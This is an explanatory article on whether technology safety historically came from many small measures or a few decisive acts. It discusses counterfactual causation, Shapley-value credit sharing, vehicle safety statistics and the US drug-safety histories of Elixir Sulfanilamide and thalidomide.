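# Dispersed effort and decisive intervention in the history of technology safety

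## What are dispersed effort and decisive intervention?

Societies have made many dangerous technologies safer over the past two centuries, but people disagree about how. Some think the safety accumulated from many partial measures, each of which removed a little of the danger. Others think it came from a few decisive acts, such as a law, a treaty or an invention. The dispute now has practical consequences for people who want companies and governments to develop artificial intelligence (AI) safely, because it affects whether they should spread their effort over many modest projects or save it for a few large ones.

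*No silver bullet*, an essay from The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, uses the history of city fires to argue for partial measures. Steam pumps, hoses, hydrants and disciplined crews made fires easier to put out. The telegraph, and later the smoke detector, brought help sooner. Electric light replaced candles and lamps, and building codes replaced wood with brick and concrete. No single measure ended the great city fires. The essay calls this defence in depth, which means several imperfect protections that can each catch what another misses. It predicts the same pattern for AI.

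In *pivotal acts means something specific*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant similarly argues that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many places where a fault could start or spread. Another replies that people can't tell from a general rule about complex systems when a situation is an exception, and considers advanced AI to be one. The first participant grants that heroic acts sometimes work, and that firefighters with emergency cooling might save a failing plant, but holds that most of the safety comes from elsewhere. The two therefore disagree largely about how much of the safety comes from each kind of effort.

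### Two terms and three questions

*Dispersed incremental effort* means that many actors each make small improvements, none of which settles the outcome alone. A *decisive intervention* is one act, by one or a few actors, without which the outcome would have been much worse or much later. The contrast between the two conflates three separate questions: how many actors took part, how large each step was, and how unevenly the effect was divided among them.

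The number of people involved does not determine the size of the steps by which safety improves. Suppose forty thousand people campaign for eleven years against a poisonous glaze on cooking pots, and a parliament then bans it in an afternoon. Many people contributed, but the change came in one large step. Or suppose one engineer designs a gas valve that closes when the flame goes out, and eight million households buy it over thirty years. Safety then improves in steps so small that no year stands out in the accident figures.

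Contributions can be uneven in either pattern, so observers who agree on the facts may still classify a case differently. Suppose a hundred hospitals each change one routine. Ninety-nine of the changes save one life a year each, and the other saves nine hundred. An observer who counts hospitals will call this dispersed effort, while one who counts lives saved will call it decisive intervention.

The counts also depend on what is treated as a single act. A building code can be counted as one decision by a city council or as several hundred rules, each prompted by a different fire. A writer can make almost any history look dispersed by dividing it finely enough, so the number of measures is weak evidence that the effort was dispersed. The Roots of Progress lists eleven things that made roads safer, from seat belts and traffic lights to moral campaigns against drunk driving, but the list would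 look the same if one of them had saved half the lives. The essay's account of fire does treat measures as unequal, rating removing the fuel well above guarding against sparks, and the automatic sprinkler above the alarm.

### What would have happened anyway

To judge how much an act mattered, one has to compare history with a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the act. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that the difference a cause makes must be "a difference from what would have happened without it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis's test keeps the past as it was until just before the act, removes the act with as small a change as possible, and lets events run on from there.

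The rule matters for political history. If parliament had not banned the glaze on the afternoon it did, the forty thousand campaigners would still have been there, and they would probably have tried again.

When an intervention reaches some people but not others, evaluators can estimate what would have happened without it by observing the people it missed. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on evaluating public policy, requires that the two groups be comparable and that the effect be large enough to distinguish from noise in the data. It adds that such comparisons are less feasible when an intervention is hard to separate from others, or when it acts on a complex and changing system. Most of the history of technology safety presents these difficulties. There is only one ozone layer and there was only one Cold War, so a claim about what would have happened without a particular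 treaty has to be based on reconstructing the steps that led to it, helped by partial comparisons such as with countries that acted later. Such claims deserve much less confidence than the result of a drug trial.

An outcome is *overdetermined* if it would have happened even with any one of its causes missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of several assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment, when the victim would have died even if any one of them had not fired. In a related case, two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator, and B holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. Philosophers call this pre-emption and distinguish it from overdetermination, because A plainly killed the dictator and B did not. Lewis reached that verdict by following the chain of events. Once A's bullet is in the air, B has given up, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends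 on A.

A historian should therefore say that A killed the dictator, but that A's act changed very little, since B would have fired. In the history of technology, the backup may be a rival inventor with a similar patent, or a second bill in another committee. Such a backup matters as much as a second bullet in judging how much difference an act made, and an act can be the true cause of a safety measure without being decisive.

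Backups are still valuable even when they turn out not to be needed. Suppose a building has two smoke alarms, each of which independently fails one time in ten. If both ring during a fire, neither one made a difference. But before the fire, removing either would have raised the chance of no alarm ringing from one in a hundred to one in ten. Lewis later extended the counterfactual test to chances, so that an event can depend on an act if the event would have been much less likely without it. For a disaster that may never happen, we can only compare chances. An act that cut the yearly risk of a nuclear war from one in fifty to one in two hundred would have been a very large achievement even if no war would have happened without it.

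Credit is also hard to divide among the forty thousand campaigners, because the ban would have passed without any one of them but not if none of them had taken part. One way to divide it is the Shapley value, which gives each contributor the effect they add by joining, averaged over all the orders in which contributors could have joined.

### Causing an outcome and bringing it forward

An act may cause an outcome that would never otherwise have happened, or it may bring forward one that was coming anyway. Suppose a senator pushes through a safety law in 1970 that would otherwise have passed in 1975, and the law saves 2,000 lives a year. By 2020 the law has saved 100,000 lives, but the senator's contribution is the 10,000 saved in the first five years, because the law would have saved the rest anyway.

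That is still a great many lives, and the definition of a decisive intervention allows for it with the words "much later". Whether a delay counts as "much later" depends on what happens during it. If the harm stops when the law arrives, a five-year delay adds five years of harm. If the damage builds up and nobody can undo it, the same delay may do far more harm, and in the worst case the remedy comes too late to help.

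The way people ordinarily talk about causes is a poor guide to how much an action mattered. People readily count a lobbyist who hastened a law among its causes, but nobody says that a lobbyist who delayed it for six years caused it. Yet a six-year delay affects as many lives as passing the law six years sooner. Delay is beneficial when the thing delayed is a hazard. A treaty that keeps a government from building a bomb for twenty years does some good even if the government eventually builds one.

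Whether a person was indispensable also depends on how one describes the outcome. A particular treaty, with its exact wording and month of agreement, depended on almost everyone in the room, but some agreement to stop making the chemical within a generation may have depended on none of them. A writer can easily show that a negotiator was indispensable to the narrow outcome and then write as if the broad one depended on the same person.

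### What to measure

Anyone who works on safety has, at least implicitly, a *theory of change*, an account of how the work is supposed to lead, step by step, to a better outcome. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) uses the term to include assumptions, stated or not, about what causes what along the way. The UK government draws the simplest kind as a chain from inputs (resources and activities) to outputs (what these deliver), outcomes (early or medium-term results) and impact (the long-term result). It also suggests writing down why each step might fail.

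In an invented campaign for motorcycle helmets, volunteers and money help bring about a helmet law, riders start to wear helmets, and fewer of them die. Someone who believes in decisive interventions will tend to credit the law, while someone who believes in dispersed effort will tend to credit the shops, police officers and parents who act after it passes. Both can be right about what contributed, because contribution is a modest claim. OECD/IsDB define it as the part an intervention plays, together with others, in bringing about a result. A shop that sold helmets contributed in this sense even if its customers would otherwise have gone to the shop next door.

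An *outcome measure* is the quantity used to judge safety, such as deaths per mile driven. The choice of measure can decide the argument, because passing a law and reducing deaths are different outcomes and may have different causes. Suppose that the helmet law passes by a single vote after one member changes sides, and that deaths per mile had already been falling by 3 per cent a year for a decade as helmets became cheaper. If deaths per mile then keep falling at the same rate, as they would have done without the law, the member's vote decided whether the law passed but did not make riders safer. Conversely, a law that was bound to pass may save lives only where one stubborn police chief enforces it.

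Medicines, cars, ozone depletion and nuclear weapons are good test cases for these distinctions because people have worked for decades to reduce each hazard, and the hazards are very different.

Medicines can poison people or fail to treat them. The American record of this hazard runs from the early twentieth century, when makers could sell almost anything, through the rise of premarket approval, which requires a company to get a regulator's agreement before selling a product. No continuous count of the harm covers those decades, so the measure is the deaths and serious injuries in each disaster caused by drugs that reached patients without good evidence of safety.

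The American record of car crash deaths runs from the spread of mass motoring in the 1920s to the present. The measure is deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, with an estimated 36,640 deaths.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. The period runs from 1974, when chemists first warned of the danger, to 2010, the deadline for phasing out production worldwide. The measure is tonnes of CFCs produced each year.

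Nuclear weapons can destroy whole cities at once. The period runs from 1945 to the present, and the measures are the number of warheads and the number of states that hold them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

Each measure has a weakness. The figure for cars is a death rate per mile, so it does not show total deaths. A country that halves its rate while doubling its mileage has as many road deaths as before. The figures also do not show why deaths fall. NHTSA listed the current transport secretary's policies alongside the 6.7 per cent drop in deaths between 2024 and 2025, but one year's drop cannot show that the policies caused it. For medicines, counting by disaster gives most weight to the scandals that prompted legislation, so it overrepresents dramatic laws relative to any slow improvement between them.

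CFC production changes soon after governments and companies act, which makes it a convenient measure for tracing causes. The ozone layer takes decades to respond because CFCs stay in the air long after factories stop making them.

The number of warheads is the least satisfactory of the four measures. The total includes retired weapons, so it can shrink while the usable stock grows. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 9,745 warheads are in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. People most want to reduce the chance of nuclear war, which nobody can observe directly. A telephone line between two capitals may lower that chance without removing any warheads. Even after a treaty scraps thousands of warheads, each side can have enough left to destroy the other.

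## How can credit be divided among joint causes?

When several causes work together, crediting each with what would not have happened without it often gives credits that don't add up to the total effect. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes two farmers who have to move a lump of hardened magma that neither can lift alone. If either had stayed at home, the lump would still be in the field, so each farmer gets credit for moving a whole lump, and the credits add up to two lumps when only one was moved.

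When an outcome is overdetermined, nobody gets any credit. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz worked out at about the same time.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases. A smoker who worked with asbestos may develop a cancer that neither exposure alone would have caused. As *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) explains, the percentages attributed to smoking and asbestos can then add up to well over 100. The paper's rule gives each exposure half the responsibility when both were active causes. Someone who only wants to prevent the disease has less need of such a rule, since removing either exposure would have prevented it. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study of smoking, treats the overlap between causes as an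 opportunity to tailor prevention.

### A thousand frontal crashes

Safety measures usually fall between these extremes. Each one reduces harm on its own, but leaves less harm for the next one to prevent. Charles Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, illustrates this with 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology.

Energy-absorbing steering columns, which give way when the driver is thrown against them, would have cut the deaths by 12.1 per cent, from 1,000 to 879. Three-point belts, which cross the lap and chest, would have cut the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, to 510, if every driver had worn one. Frontal air bags would have cut those by another 25.3 per cent, to 381. Together the three features would have saved 619 drivers. Kahane credits 121 of these to the columns, 369 to the belts and 129 to the air bags.

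These shares follow the order in which the features came into use. Kahane starts from the deaths that occurred in modern cars, removes the features in turn, newest first, and estimates that they saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. He notes that another order would leave the total unchanged but might divide it differently.

The difference can be large. Suppose each feature cuts deaths by a fixed percentage, whatever else is in the car. If air bags had come first, they would have saved 253 of the 1,000 drivers instead of 129. Belts would then have saved 314, and steering columns, coming last, only 52. The credit given to air bags would nearly double, even though the devices were the same, because they would have arrived before belts had saved many of the same people.

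*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) also divides a joint effect by placing its causes, here risk factors, in a fixed sequence. A sequence makes sense when one cause acts through another. In a crash, however, the belt, column and air bag all act within a fraction of a second, and when they were invented does not affect how well they work.

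### The Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives the formula:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

$n$ is the number of contributors, $S$ is any group that includes contributor $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group would achieve on its own. The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds to the rest of the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the contributors in which the other members of $S$, and no one else, come before $i$.

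The steering columns, belts and air bags can be added in six different orders. In the two orders where the steering columns come first, they save 121 drivers. They save 90.4 when only air bags come before them and 70.2 when only belts do. In the remaining two orders, they come last and save 52.4. Averaged over all six orders, the steering columns save about 85 drivers. The same calculation gives about 346 for belts and 189 for air bags.

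| How the credit is worked out | Columns | Belts | Air bags | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added in Kahane's order | 121 | 369 | 129 | 619 |
| Added in the reverse order | 52 | 314 | 253 | 619 |
| Each added alone to a 1960 car | 121 | 420 | 253 | 794 |
| Each removed alone from a car with all three | 52 | 276 | 129 | 457 |
| Shapley value | 85 | 346 | 189 | 619 (before rounding) |

The two rows that don't sum to 619 are both answers to a counterfactual question. They differ because one starts from a car with none of the features and the other from a car with all three.

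Every row except Kahane's depends on the three percentages being independent, which nobody has shown. Kahane took the 12.1 per cent for steering columns from unbelted drivers. The 42 per cent for belts applies to cars that already had the columns, and the 25.3 per cent for air bags applies to belted drivers in such cars. Each figure therefore fits its place in his sequence. An air bag might do more or less for an unbelted driver, which would change the Shapley shares.

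Shapley's rule is appealing because it follows from a few simple conditions. The shares must add up to the total, and anyone who never adds anything must get nothing. Contributors who play identical parts must get equal shares. If two separate undertakings are combined, each contributor's share must equal the sum of their shares in the two. Sobolev notes that no other rule satisfies all the conditions. The rule gives each farmer half a lump, and gives Newton and Leibniz each half the credit for calculus.

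A contributor who could be replaced gets less credit but still gets some. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) imagines traders who each own one glove. A matching pair is worth a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove receives about 67 cents and the owners of the right gloves receive about 17 cents each. The counterfactual test would give the owners of the right gloves nothing, because either could have replaced the other.

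The rule's result depends on who counts as a contributor. Sempere supposes that an Indian state vaccinates 30 per cent of its 10 million people, and that a charity raises this to 35 per cent by sending reminders. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. If the government consists of ten bodies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000 for the same work.

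Kahane's belts can also be split into two contributors, because a belt does nothing until somebody fastens it. If the belt and a law requiring drivers to wear it are counted separately, their combined share drops from 346 to 322, and the air bags' share rises from 189 to 205. Historians who use the Shapley value therefore still have to decide what to treat as a single act, just as they do when they count the measures that made cities safer from fire.

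### Credit and decisions

Sempere wrote for people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and recommended the Shapley value for choosing projects as well as for sharing credit. Suppose that twenty people can either join a project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. Someone who considers only what would be lost without them counts the full 100 as their contribution to the joint project, and so joins it. If all twenty reason this way, they achieve 100 when they could have achieved 200 by working alone. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so people who compare Shapley shares will work alone and achieve 200 in total.

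Sempere makes a similar point about cost. If saving one life takes $5,000 from each of four organisations, each can truthfully report that the life would have been lost without its contribution. But the next life will cost $20,000, and a government planning to expand the programme needs to know that.

The main objection to choosing by shares of credit is older than Sempere's proposal. Philosophy Now retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a hundred people will die unless four rescuers all join a mission. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If the other three are going anyway, the fourth should join them. But a rescuer who counted only an equal share of the credit would compare twenty-five lives with fifty and leave, and fifty fewer people would survive. Parfit was attacking equal shares, which are cruder than Shapley values, but a Shapley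 value leads to the same error if it averages over orders of joining that the other rescuers' commitment has already ruled out.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) uses this case to argue against another philosopher, Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor who pays for a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria, when the nets' developers and the boy's mother also helped. The essay replies that each of them can have full credit, because the credits don't have to add up to the number of lives saved. A reader gets closer to the source of the disagreement, commenting that Wenar was asking how to share out praise while Parfit was asking how to choose between two acts.

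The essay also considers a case in which each of the four rescuers could save fifty people by working alone. It says each should think harder about what the others will do. If one rescuer's leaving would lead the other three to work alone too, leaving results in 200 lives saved instead of 100. If the others would join the mission regardless, the rescuer should join as well. This is good advice for each rescuer, but it doesn't solve the group's problem. When all four correctly expect the others to join, all four join and save a hundred fewer people than they could have. None of them can improve the result by changing course alone, so they have to talk to each other.

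Parfit had once argued that people should sometimes consider the effects of what they do together. In a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew that claim and defended judging each act by its own effects.

A vaccine example shows how either rule can mislead. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* considers three teams trying to make a Covid vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. In the replies, one commenter supposes that a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One attempt has an expected net gain of 2, and so do two attempts together. A third adds only 1 unit of expected benefit, so it isn't worth its cost.

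If each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, all three stay out and nobody makes a vaccine. If each goes by its Shapley value, it expects a benefit of about 2.3, slightly more than the cost. All three then go ahead, and the net gain is 1 instead of 2. The commenter proposed that the teams agree on how many should try. The post's author conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool", but maintained that large funders make a mistake when they treat other funders' plans as fixed, because other funders respond to what the large ones do.

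That concession seems right. A person deciding what to do next should compare what will happen under each option, including how other people will react. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a prize, a bill or the blame for an accident, where people want the shares to add up to the total and nobody is choosing between projects.

Even for sharing credit, the formula is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of what every combination of contributors would have achieved. Three contributors have eight combinations, including the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. Côté and Steuwer accept the Shapley value in principle, but argue that charity evaluators can rarely calculate it for campaigns that succeed only once enough people have joined, since nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

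The Shapley value has a more basic limitation for the dispute over decisive interventions, because it can assign the same credit whether or not any individual was decisive. If a treaty needed all three of its negotiators, each was decisive and gets a third of the credit. If any one of the three could have secured it alone, none was decisive, but each still gets a third. Equal Shapley shares are therefore no evidence that an achievement came from dispersed effort. To determine whether it did, a historian needs evidence of what would have happened without each participant.

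### Testing a historical counterfactual

The best evidence usually comes from a comparison group. NHTSA first estimated the effects of many safety features by comparing the crash records of cars built just before and just after a model received the feature. The drivers and roads were much the same, so a difference in deaths probably came from the feature, unless the maker changed something else in the same year. Economists have also used a comparison group to study whether the ozone treaty prompted research into substitutes for CFCs.

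But the comparison has to match the question. NHTSA's comparison measures the effect of a feature, which may differ from the effect of the law that required it. Kahane includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before a standard applied, and by improvements that no standard required. His baseline is a world in which cars stayed as they were in 1960 and nobody wore a seat belt. Crediting regulators with all those lives assumes that manufacturers would have improved nothing for half a century without regulation.

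When there is no comparison group, researchers can extend the earlier trend. Suppose a country starts inspecting steam boilers, and yearly explosions fall from 100 to 50 over the next decade. If explosions had already been falling by 4 per cent a year, they would have reached about 66 without inspection. Inspection would then be credited with preventing about 16 explosions a year by the end of the decade, rather than 50.

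Trends can change for reasons unrelated to an intervention. In Kahane's figures, deaths among occupants of American cars and light trucks fell from 38,739 in 1973 to 31,145 in 1974, and he suggests that an energy crisis, fuel prices or a slowing economy may explain such temporary drops. A vehicle standard that started that winter would have looked very effective. Lawmakers also tend to act after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. Companies that expect a law may change their products early, which makes the improvement look like part of the old trend.

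Comparison with a similar country that did not act can reveal some of these errors. If boiler explosions fell by a quarter over the same decade in a neighbouring country without inspections, a similar fall at home would have left 75 a year, so the law gets credit for preventing 25 a year. The gap between 16 and 25 gives a rough idea of how uncertain the estimate is. But no two countries are quite alike, and the one that passed the law may have done so because its public already cared more about boiler safety. The law can also reduce explosions in the neighbouring country if manufacturers build one safer boiler for both markets, and the comparison then understates the law's effect.

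None of these methods works well for an invention or a negotiation that happened only once. In such cases, the most useful evidence is how close rivals were to doing the same thing. Patent applications, laboratory notebooks, draft bills and meeting minutes can show this, and therefore whether an act brought the outcome forward by five months or twenty years. If rivals had tried and failed for years, that suggests the successful act mattered a great deal.

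A rival is a backup only if it could have done the same job. Three Western vaccines against Covid won approval at about the same time, which suggests the world could have managed without any one of them. But according to one reply in the discussion of vaccines, many Americans might have refused a Chinese vaccine, and governments wanted production at home, so the same vaccine from a different maker might have reached fewer people.

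Rivals can also be hard to find because many give up when somebody else succeeds. A ministry that was drafting its own ban may drop it once a treaty makes it unnecessary, and the draft may survive only in an archive.

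## What made medicines safer?

In the familiar account, American medicines became safer through laws passed after two disasters and the work of one government reviewer. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that was causing severe birth defects abroad. Congress made the law stricter in 1962. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars often explain new regulation this way, as politicians' response to public anger over a dramatic event.

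All of this happened, and some of these acts may have been decisive. But the acts that produced the laws were mostly different from those that kept dangerous drugs away from patients.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, worked well against streptococcal infections as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. No law required a safety test. A few simple animal experiments, or a search of the medical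 journals, would have revealed the danger.

On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. The association's laboratory identified the poison and warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York, and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the elixir. They went through thousands of order slips, tracked down 200 salesmen, and looked for patients, some of whose prescriptions gave no address. With help from local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

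If the recovered stock had been as deadly as the six gallons that people drank, it would have killed about 4,000 more. The real number would have been lower because public warnings had already gone out, but the search probably saved many lives. The FDA could seize the product only because it was misbranded, as the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

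By then, a bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had spent five years in Congress, according to *Part II*, a chapter of FDA's official history. Journalists and consumer groups supported it. FDA officials had assembled an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Ballentine writes that most of the arguments about the bill were over by 1937, but Congress was not acting on it. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938.

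Some replacement for the 1906 law would therefore probably have passed within a few years even without the poisoning. It is harder to say whether the new law would have included premarket approval. Ballentine says Congress added the section on new drugs to prevent another such tragedy. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the FDA more of the credit in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency's drug regulation. According to a former FDA employee's review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, Carpenter found that officials had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. Because most of the victims were Black men, the poisoning received little press coverage until a government report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. On this account, the deaths gave officials an opportunity to gain that power, but they still had to work for it.

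The Act had a serious weakness. A company could start selling a new drug sixty days after applying unless the FDA objected, so a reviewer who missed the deadline had in effect approved the drug.

### Thalidomide at the FDA

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. William S. Merrell, Grünenthal's American licensee, applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that she had joined the FDA only the month before, and that her supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

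Two colleagues reviewed the application with Kelsey, and all three found faults. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed that Merrell had mistranslated some of the German documents. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, a 2026 retelling, adds that Geismar found gaps in the account of the drug's composition and strength. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the drug was absorbed. Animals had tolerated enormous doses, but that proved little if most of the drug never entered their blood. Kelsey reviewed the human studies, about thirty doctors' reports, most of which read more like testimonials than research.

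Any one of the three reviewers could hold up the application alone, and in January 1961 Geismar still had questions about the chemistry. The FDA never formally rejected thalidomide. Each time the sixty-day review period was about to end, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that the application was incomplete, and the company had to send more evidence.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for long periods. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. She also reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves in a few months might harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months, and asked what was known about its use in pregnancy. Merrell had studied it only in late pregnancy. The company declined to do a longer study but offered to print a warning on the label.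 Its staff telephoned and visited Kelsey repeatedly and complained to her superiors, who supported her.

Kelsey did not suspect that thalidomide would stop limbs from growing. In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, and Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, independently connected the drug with the malformed babies they were seeing. Grünenthal withdrew it from sale in Germany at the end of November. Merrell told Kelsey about this on 30 November and withdrew its application the following March.

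*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 babies. The FDA found about seventeen cases in the United States. Ten came from pills that Merrell had handed out, and in the others the mothers had got the drug overseas. Merrell had given 2.5 million tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials, and had told many of them not to bother much with records. Kelsey warned that the FDA's count was incomplete, because it left out stillbirths and miscarriages and some doctors had no record of who had taken the pills.

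### How much depended on Kelsey?

Canada's experience suggests roughly how many injuries the delay prevented. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, Merrell sold thalidomide there for almost a year before withdrawing it in March 1962. More than a hundred Canadian children were born with injuries from the drug. The United States had about nine times as many births, so a similar period of sale might have injured about a thousand children. The number would have been smaller if approval had come late in 1961, and larger if Merrell had started selling the drug by Christmas 1960, as it had hoped.

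It is less clear how much of this difference was due to Kelsey personally. Warsh's *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science* (2018) follows Carpenter in stressing that she belonged to a team that applied new professional standards. Carpenter traces those standards to the 1940s and 1950s, when FDA reviewers gradually came to expect more of companies than the 1938 Act explicitly required. Kelsey's first complaint about thalidomide, that Merrell's claims went beyond its evidence, fits this description because the law then required proof only of safety. She later said she had accepted her medal on behalf of many federal workers.

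Yet the standards still depended on the people applying them. Historians quoted by WETA say that companies' tests in this period were often careless and that FDA reviewers often approved the drugs anyway. Geismar's objections alone would probably have kept thalidomide off the market for Christmas 1960, but a company can usually fix incomplete chemistry within months. The nerve damage and the question about pregnancy were the main reasons the drug stayed off the market through the rest of 1961. A more typical reviewer might have missed Florence's letter or settled for the warning label. Without Kelsey, thalidomide would more likely than not have gone on sale during 1961, and hundreds of American children would have been injured. This is impossible to confirm because nobody knows who else would have received the file.

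Hooper and Henderson take a much less flattering view of Kelsey. They cite Solomon Steiner, who says he worked with her at the drug maker Lederle after she left the FDA. He claims she delayed the application because she had lost some of Merrell's papers. His story is hard to believe. According to WETA, Kelsey worked at the FDA until she was 90, and the link with Lederle in her own account is a fellowship in the 1950s. Lost papers also wouldn't explain why Geismar and Oyama found faults too.

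Their stronger argument is that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide and might have approved it in the end, which is quite possible. The delay was enough because people in other countries were already taking the drug, and during those fourteen months doctors there discovered the harm. Americans were protected partly because children in Germany and Australia had been injured. If every country had delayed and then begun selling thalidomide in the same month, the delay would only have postponed the discovery.

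### The stalled bill and the leak

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of its high prices. He wanted to shorten patents, curb marketing and make companies prove their drugs worked. FDA officials helped draft the reforms. By mid-1962 the bill was nearly dead, and Warsh says neither house of Congress nor President Kennedy showed much interest in it.

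News of thalidomide had not helped so far. *Time* magazine reported on the malformed babies in February 1962 and gave the drug's American brand name. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, spent six weeks investigating in Germany and returned with photographs and case histories. She briefed Kelsey on 6 April, addressed a meeting of doctors on 11 April and testified to a committee of Congress. *The New York Times* covered the findings on page 37.

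One of Kefauver's aides then offered *The Washington Post* a different story about the same events, in which a government doctor had saved the country. Morton Mintz's article appeared on the front page on 15 July. Carpenter calls it "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and by October both houses had passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously. Price competition had been much of the bill's original purpose, but *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that the final version left out most of the measures on it.

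The leak may well have decided whether the bill passed in 1962. The facts had been public for months without prompting Congress to act, and the bill was close to failure. Still, the story might have come out anyway. Since April the FDA had been preparing to visit more than a thousand doctors to collect the remaining pills, and some of the patients were pregnant. Any reporter who followed those visits would have found an alarming story, but it might have lacked a heroine or come too late for that session of Congress.

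Kelsey's caution was probably not needed to pass the law. If the FDA had approved thalidomide, Congress would have faced an American disaster instead of a narrow escape, and would probably have acted at least as firmly.

Britain acted after the thalidomide disaster without a Kelsey or a Kefauver. The drug had been on sale there, and no law required companies to show that a new medicine was safe. In 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, and from 1964 companies voluntarily submitted new medicines to it. Doctors began reporting suspected side effects on yellow cards. The Medicines Act of 1968 made licensing compulsory. This suggests that the United States would also have tightened its rules within about a decade if the 1962 bill had failed, although the American rules might have been different.

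### Would the 1962 rules have stopped thalidomide?

The amendments, and the regulations that followed in 1963, changed four main things.

| | Under the 1938 Act | After 1962–63 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must prove | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works as claimed |
| If the FDA does not reply in time | The company may sell | The company may not sell |
| Before testing on people | The company may send the drug to qualified doctors if it is labelled as experimental | The company must give the FDA its evidence and its plan for the trial |
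| Patients in trials | No requirement to ask them | Doctors must obtain their consent |

Hooper and Henderson object that proof of effectiveness had nothing to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was dangerous, and Kelsey stopped it using the power the FDA already had to keep dangerous drugs off the market. They also quote two drug researchers who believe thalidomide would have passed the tests that companies ran after 1962, because the usual laboratory rodents would not have revealed the problem. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing published in January 2026, likewise says that the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. Researchers produced the defects in rabbits only after they knew what to look for. A trial of a sleeping pill would also have included few women in early pregnancy, when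 the damage occurs.

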